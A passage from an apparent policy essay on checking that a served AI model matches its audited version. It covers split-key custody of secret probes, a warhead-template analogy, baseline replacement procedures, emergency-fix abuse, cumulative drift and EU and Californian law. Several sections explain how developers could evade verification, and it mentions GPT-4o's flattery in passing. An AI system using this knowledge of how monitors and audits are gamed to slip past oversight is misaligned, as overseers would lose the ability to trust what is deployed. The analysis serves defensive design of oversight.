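A digest doesn't have to be secret, so several organisations can each keep a complete copy. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of being able to corrupt each independent holder, and the holders fail independently. If three such holders each keep a copy, the developer would have to change all three to avoid a detectable mismatch. The chance of that is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If the developer keeps one of the three copies itself, the chance rises to 0.05², or 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single independent holder.

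Each extra copy of the secret probes makes a leak more likely, because the developer needs to obtain only one. If each complete copy independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of three leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

Split keys solve this problem. The auditor encrypts the probes and divides the key among several holders so that, for example, any two of three can recover it but one alone learns nothing. Adi Shamir's method from 1979 does this with a straight line. Suppose the key is 42 and the auditor picks 17 as a random number. The shares are:

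- Share 1: 42 + 17 = 59
- Share 2: 42 + 2 × 17 = 76
- Share 3: 42 + 3 × 17 = 93

Anyone with shares 1 and 2 can subtract them to get 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. Someone with only the 59 can't tell whether the key is 42 and the random number is 17, or the key is 50 and the random number is 9. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives no information about the key.

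If all three holders are independent, the developer gets the key only if it corrupts at least two of them:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

Giving the developer one of the shares, perhaps as a gesture of fairness, destroys the benefit. It then needs only one of the other two, and its chance of success is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 9.75%

That is nearly twice the 5% risk of giving the whole key to one independent holder.

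Holders can also lose their shares. The table assumes a separate 5% chance of loss or refusal for each independent holder.

| Arrangement | Chance that the developer gets the key | Chance that nobody can use it when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One independent holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three complete copies with independent holders | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three shares, all with independent holders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
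| Any two of three shares, one with the developer | 9.75% | 9.75% if the developer refuses to help |
| All three shares required, all with independent holders | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three shares is a sensible compromise because it tolerates one dishonest holder or one lost share. But the risk figures assume that the holders fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that one event exposes all three shares, such as a break-in at a cloud company they all use, the risk of a leak rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%. Three organisations with the same main funder might also fail together.

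Splitting the key protects the probes only while they are in storage. Before the verifier can use any, two holders have to combine their shares, and the computer that combines them can read everything the key decrypts. The auditor should therefore encrypt the probes in small batches, each with its own key, so that a corrupt verifier could leak one batch but not the whole reserve.

The audited weights need their own arrangement. An auditor may want them later to resolve an alarm, but the developer will be reluctant to give anyone a copy. The developer already knows the weights, so giving it a share of the key does no harm here. An outside company could store an encrypted copy, with the key split among the developer, the auditor and a regulator so that any two shares would decrypt it. The auditor and the regulator could then open the copy even if the developer refused. A thief who hadn't also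 broken into the developer's systems would need both of their shares, and the chance of that is 0.25%. A digest in a public log would show whether anyone had replaced the encrypted file.

### The hard case: warhead templates

Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on how to keep a record that inspectors must not read and the inspected country must not alter. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to confirm that each container holds a real warhead of the declared type, because the host country could present a fake and keep the real one. They could measure the radiation from the container, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

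One solution is a template, a measurement taken from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Equipment compares each later warhead with the template and shows inspectors only a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a prototype, the Trusted Radiation Identification System.

The template contains the same secrets as the warhead, so the host can't let the inspectors take a copy. The inspectors can't leave it with the host alone, since the host might replace it with a template made from a fake warhead. The usual proposal is joint custody, in which the template stays in the host country in a container that both sides seal and open only together. If the template is a computer file, the inspectors can also keep a digest of the encrypted version and check the file against it before each use.

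Joint custody still doesn't settle whether the original warhead was genuine or who should build the measuring equipment. Inspectors might reduce the first doubt by choosing a warhead at random from missiles already in service, where a country would be unlikely to keep fakes. The host fears that the equipment might secretly record the measurement, and the inspectors fear that it might report a match whatever it measures. A common suggestion is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors pick one to use and another to take apart. Brundage and colleagues propose similar destructive tests on samples of AI hardware at AAL-4.

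In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the inspectors need no stored template. The host secretly loads radiation detectors with starting counts that a genuine warhead would raise to a fixed total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one position, the host loads 700. Any genuine warhead then gives a total of 1,000, from which the inspectors learn nothing about the 300. A fake that added only 250 would give a total of 950.

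The host could cheat by loading 750 for the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the item under test and which on a reference warhead. If one set is false, there is a one-in-two chance that the inspectors use it on the reference warhead and get the wrong total. The chance of escaping detection in all five of five rounds is 1/32, or about 3%. The method removes the secret record, but the two sides still have to guard the reference warhead together.

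AI models are easier to verify than warheads in one important respect, because copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas two warheads of the same type never give exactly the same measurement. A public digest can therefore replace the secret template, and joint custody is necessary only for the probes and any stored copy of the weights.

In an AI agreement between rival states, the harder part would be finding somewhere to compare the running model with the record. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments to confirm that the deployed model is the one the other side evaluated, but warn that today's chips may not withstand a determined government. They also discuss having a verifier rerun part of the other side's computing work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets.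 No such data centre exists yet, and building one would take years of research. They argue that physical inspections could often make up for the technology's limits in the meantime.

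## Authorised updates, alarms and legal duties

An AI developer may update a model several times in one year, whereas two countries could use the same warhead template for years. Each model update requires a new baseline, and anyone who can make that change alone can undo all the other protections.

Suppose an auditor recorded the baseline from the right model, three independent organisations hold copies of the digest, and the developer's servers attest to every connection. The developer then retrains the model, calls it version 1.1 and supplies a new digest as the value to expect. Attestation and recomputation with the new weights both match, and so does a behavioural fingerprint if the verifier has taken a new baseline from version 1.1. Every check has worked correctly, but no outsider has tested version 1.1.

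The log would still show that the developer had replaced the baseline. That helps little if developers do so every month, because customers will come to see new entries as routine. Customers need to know whether someone independent approved the replacement.

### How to replace a baseline

A procedure with five steps would let developers update their models without letting them approve their own baselines:

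1. The developer tells the holder and the auditor what it plans to change, why and when.
2. The developer enters a commitment to the new configuration in the transparency log, with a reference to the old entry.
3. The auditor draws fresh tests, runs as many as the change calls for, and takes a new fingerprint in the same session.
4. The holder confirms that the auditor's results belong to the new commitment and countersigns the entry. Customers' software accepts no baseline without this signature.
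5. The holder keeps the old record and notes the dates on which it applied.

The notice in the first step is separate from the retirement notice that providers give customers, and it can stay confidential until the release. The holder checks only that an auditor tested this configuration and that the results met limits set in advance. Unless a law forbids it, the developer can still release the model without the countersignature, but it can't claim that the audit covers the new version. The holder should also have to meet a deadline and explain any refusal, since a slow or hostile holder could otherwise deny a certificate to a harmless update.

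Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A certificate could list the digests of the weights, system prompt and filters it covers, so that it would lapse as soon as the developer changed any of them, without anyone having to prove bad intent.

Keeping the old record lets investigators work out later which version caused some harm. It remains unclear, for example, which version of Grok generated the images in late 2025. The old record also lets the developer return quickly to a version that has already passed. The holder should also keep the unused probes for that version, so that the verifier has fresh questions to ask if the developer brings it back.

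A full audit after every correction would be too expensive, so the amount of retesting should depend on the change:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New servers, with the same files and settings | A behavioural fingerprint, compared with the existing baseline |
| New system prompt, filter or settings | Tests of the behaviour the change is aimed at, and a random selection from the full audit |
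| Retrained or compressed weights | A full audit |

The developer shouldn't decide which row of the table applies to an update. If the log holds separate digests for the weights, the prompt and the serving software, anyone can see which of them changed.

The size of an edit does not reliably indicate its effect. The employee who altered Grok's prompt in February 2025 only had to add an instruction. Changing a setting can also affect a model's performance. Richardeau and colleagues cite research in which raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed benchmark scores by as much as 10%.

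The random selection is meant to catch unexpected side effects, but it will often miss them. If a change damages one of 40 areas of behaviour and the auditor picks 10 areas at random, the chance of testing the damaged one is 25%. The auditor should therefore repeat the full audit after a set number of updates, even if each one looked minor.

### When a safety fix cannot wait

A developer could fairly object that some fixes are too urgent for this procedure. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late one Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery. If OpenAI had needed a countersignature first, millions of people might have used the faulty version for longer. Delay would be even worse if attackers were already exploiting a weakness.

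The developer should be free to deploy such a fix first, provided the holder countersigns within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. The developer can still publish the commitment before the release, since that takes seconds, and only the retest and the signature have to wait. The log would mark the entry as provisional. If the deadline passed without a countersignature, the audit would stop covering the model.

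Returning to an earlier version would be simpler still, because the log already contains a countersigned entry for it. OpenAI would have needed a provisional entry only for the Sunday prompt. When it restored the previous version the next day, a verifier could have compared that version with the old baseline.

A developer could abuse this exception by calling every update urgent. With one emergency update a month and three days' grace for each, the model would be unverified for 36 days a year, or about 10% of the time. If each update also restarted the grace period, the developer could avoid a retest indefinitely by releasing one every two days. The grace period should therefore run from the first change that the holder has not countersigned. The auditor should also review afterwards whether each update was urgent, and a developer that repeatedly misused the exception should lose it.

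*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes rules for supervising robots and other autonomous systems after certification. A confirmed deviation automatically narrows what the system may do, but widening its permissions requires human review. A similar rule could limit the emergency exception to fixes that block a kind of request or switch off a function, so an update that gave the model new tools would have to wait. The auditor should still test these fixes afterwards, because a restriction can also do harm, for example if a new filter blocks questions about an overdose.

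### Many small changes

Comparing each update only with the previous version can also miss cumulative change. Suppose a verifier treats a model as unchanged if its behavioural fingerprint has moved by no more than 0.05. If the developer makes three updates that each move the fingerprint by 0.04 in the same direction, every update passes, even though the fingerprint has moved by 0.12 in total.

| Update | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the original |
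|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Every update passes against the previous version, yet the model ends up more than twice as far from the original as the tolerance allows. The developer may not have intended this, since each team may have made only a small improvement. Updates in unrelated directions add up more slowly. Three updates of 0.04 at right angles to one another leave the model 0.04 × √3, or about 0.07, from the original, which is still too far. Updates in opposite directions can cancel out.

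The verifier should therefore compare the model with the previous version, to catch sudden changes, and with the last version that passed a full audit, to catch gradual ones. In the example, the second update would trigger a full audit. If the model passed, it would become the new reference point for gradual change.

That audit has to use fixed limits, or the same problem returns. If the auditor only requires each model to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by five points over five audits. A fixed limit, such as allowing at most 5% of answers to be harmful, stays the same from one audit to the next.

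Eide and Holt replace the single reference point with a certified region, a range of behaviour that the certification allows. They define the deviation at time *t* as

Δ(*t*) = the distance from the system's state *S*(*t*) to the nearest point in the certified region *B*

The deviation is zero inside the region. Suppose the auditor certifies a model on condition that it refuses at least 97% of a set of dangerous requests and at most 4% of a set of harmless ones. An update that changes the figures from 99% and 2% to 98% and 3% stays inside the region. An update that lowers the first figure to 95% is two percentage points outside it. The developer can improve the model within the region without asking permission each time, and the region stays fixed when the model changes. In the earlier example, a region extending 0.05 from the original would give the three updates deviations of 0, 0.03 and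 0.07.

In practice, Eide and Holt expect supervisors to track many measurements of the model, its abilities, its performance in use and its environment, instead of one distance. If the environment has changed so much that the old baseline no longer fits, they call for a new certification or a revision of the conditions it covers. The same could happen to a chatbot that was audited for office work but that people now use for medical advice. Its digest would still match, but the audit would provide little evidence about its current use.

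ARC-2 is a preprint, and Eide and Holt have not tested it on real or simulated data, which they call its most important gap. They also leave open how to combine different kinds of measurement and where to set the thresholds. These two choices largely determine whether a supervisor gets useful warnings or constant false alarms.

American medical device law already lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes in advance. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress added in 2022, removes this requirement if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device include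 a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the version that the current guidance replaced, the manufacturer sets the tests' pass criteria before making the changes. A plan can even cover changes that software makes automatically. Unlike the statute, the recommendations are not binding.

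The statute also addresses drift through a series of small changes. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change plan, the manufacturer must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. A manufacturer therefore can't let a device drift and then use the latest version as the standard for its next product. Drift from one product to the next is still possible, because each newly cleared device can become a reference. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA also asked manufacturers to discuss how each change would affect the others and what their combined effect would be, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023).

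AI auditors and developers could agree on similar plans for security patches, new servers and changes to filters. Such plans are less suited to retraining a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all the possible effects of retraining beforehand. A medical device plan also relies on the manufacturer to run the tests it promised. If the AI developer is the party being monitored, an outside verifier would have to repeat some of the developer's tests.

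### What should follow an alarm

An alarm may mean that the developer has made an unapproved change, but it may also come from chance, a new server or a mistake by the verifier. The response should start with cheap steps that do little damage if the alarm is false:

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test with unused probes | One alarm | The verifier |
| Ask for the change record | A second alarm | The verifier, who also informs the auditor |
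| Inspect the running model | A change record that is late, incomplete or doesn't explain the difference | The auditor, or a regulator if the developer refuses |
| Suspend reliance on the audit | A digest that doesn't match, answers the audited model would hardly ever give, or a refusal to allow inspection | Whoever issued the certificate |
| Recertify | A full audit of the corrected or new configuration | The auditor and the holder |

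The change record is the developer's list of everything it deployed and when, with digests. If it shows that the developer moved to new hardware on the day of the alarm and changed nothing else, the auditor may need only a quick check of the digests. The auditor can use the record to explain an alarm, but not to settle a serious dispute, because the developer writes it.

The first step matters most for methods with many false alarms, such as FLIPS when it is used on unfamiliar configurations. Acting on a single alarm from such a method would usually mean punishing an honest developer.

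Refusing an inspection has to have a consequence, or a developer with something to hide would always refuse. Suspending reliance on the audit is a reasonable one because it lets customers know that the audit no longer supports any conclusion about the model they are using, without declaring the developer guilty.

Eide and Holt also want a second observation before a bad result counts, because otherwise a supervisor who always acts on the worst reading would eventually restrict almost every system. They would accept a single reading if other evidence ruled out measurement error. For an AI model, a digest taken properly from the running server would meet that standard.

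Suspending reliance on a model doesn't require switching it off. Eide and Holt describe a robot that loses its authorisation while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Stopping at once could injure the patient, so the robot should first reach a safe position and hand over to a person. A hospital or bank that depends on a language model may likewise need time to change its procedures. The certificate can lapse immediately while staff check the model's answers more closely or move urgent work elsewhere.

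People may also try to trigger alarms on purpose. Eide and Holt warn that false monitoring signals could force a dangerous stop and that suppressed signals could hide a real problem. A competitor might supply invented answers to get a rival's certificate suspended. The auditor should therefore confirm that the stored answers match the commitment in the log and collect the new answers independently.

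After a suspension, the developer needs a credible way to return the model to service. Eide and Holt point out that a permanent suspension would give operators a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. They propose a period in which people confirm every important action, then a supervised trial, and then an audit of the cause and the repair. Any confirmed failure would become a compulsory part of the next certification test. For a language model, the auditor would add the questions that exposed the change and new ones on the same subject, since the developer may have trained the model on the originals.

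### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply.

The code requires developers to record changes but not necessarily to announce them. Under its transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories update their documentation when they release a new version of a model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sees the documentation only if it asks. A separate chapter on safety and security adds duties for models that pose systemic risks.

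California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law requires them to report tampering only if it causes serious harm. A smaller authorised change, such as a new filter, could fall outside both requirements.

Neither the AI Act's power of evaluation nor California's new law on AI auditors requires an outsider to check routinely that the served model is the audited one. The AI Act comes closer, because Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office "may" evaluate a model to assess compliance when it has too little information, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts, and a provider that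 refuses access faces a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, makes this power well suited to checking a baseline. The European Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. An expert could therefore compute a digest from the running model and compare it with the audited one. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's activity, which would help keep probes secret. When it appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

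In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. A confirmed mismatch could form part of that evidence but wouldn't be enough alone, because changing a model is not in itself an infringement.

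The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to monitor whether their systems still comply. Under this duty, providers verify their own compliance. Eide and Holt designed ARC-2 partly to meet the duty, and they note that the EU has postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems.

California's SB 813 could eventually supply independent verifiers. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one. It also doesn't require anyone to report changes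 to a model or to compare the served model with the audited one.

These organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, but only at market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest pressure, but they do not include the random assignment, common fund and repeat checks used in Gujarat. The agency could ask for stronger safeguards when it writes its criteria.

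An auditor hired under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could compare the audited model with the one being served, but only if the developer agreed to this in the contract.

European rules leave the record with the developer. Signatories of the EU code keep each version of their documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market, and promise to protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers tampering by an intruder or a mistake by an employee better than it covers a company that deliberately changes its own records. Such a company would still be taking a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and that providers face fines for misleading or incomplete answers. But if the developer holds the only copy, the office may find it hard to prove that someone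 altered it.

The code's standard form includes an entry for "model authenticity". IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* reproduces the instructions, which call for any available evidence of the model's origin. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. A web address stays the same when the model behind it changes, so it can't serve as a baseline for hosted models, where customers most need one. The AI Office could improve the form considerably by asking for a hash in both cases and sending a copy to an independent holder.

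SB 813 doesn't name a holder for the baseline, although an auditor can lose its designation for failing to keep adequate documentation. The law also gives developers a reason to want a good record, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, though not decisive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by a model. The developer would have to persuade the court that the model that passed the audit was the one that caused the harm, and a baseline held by someone else would be much better evidence of this than the developer's own files.
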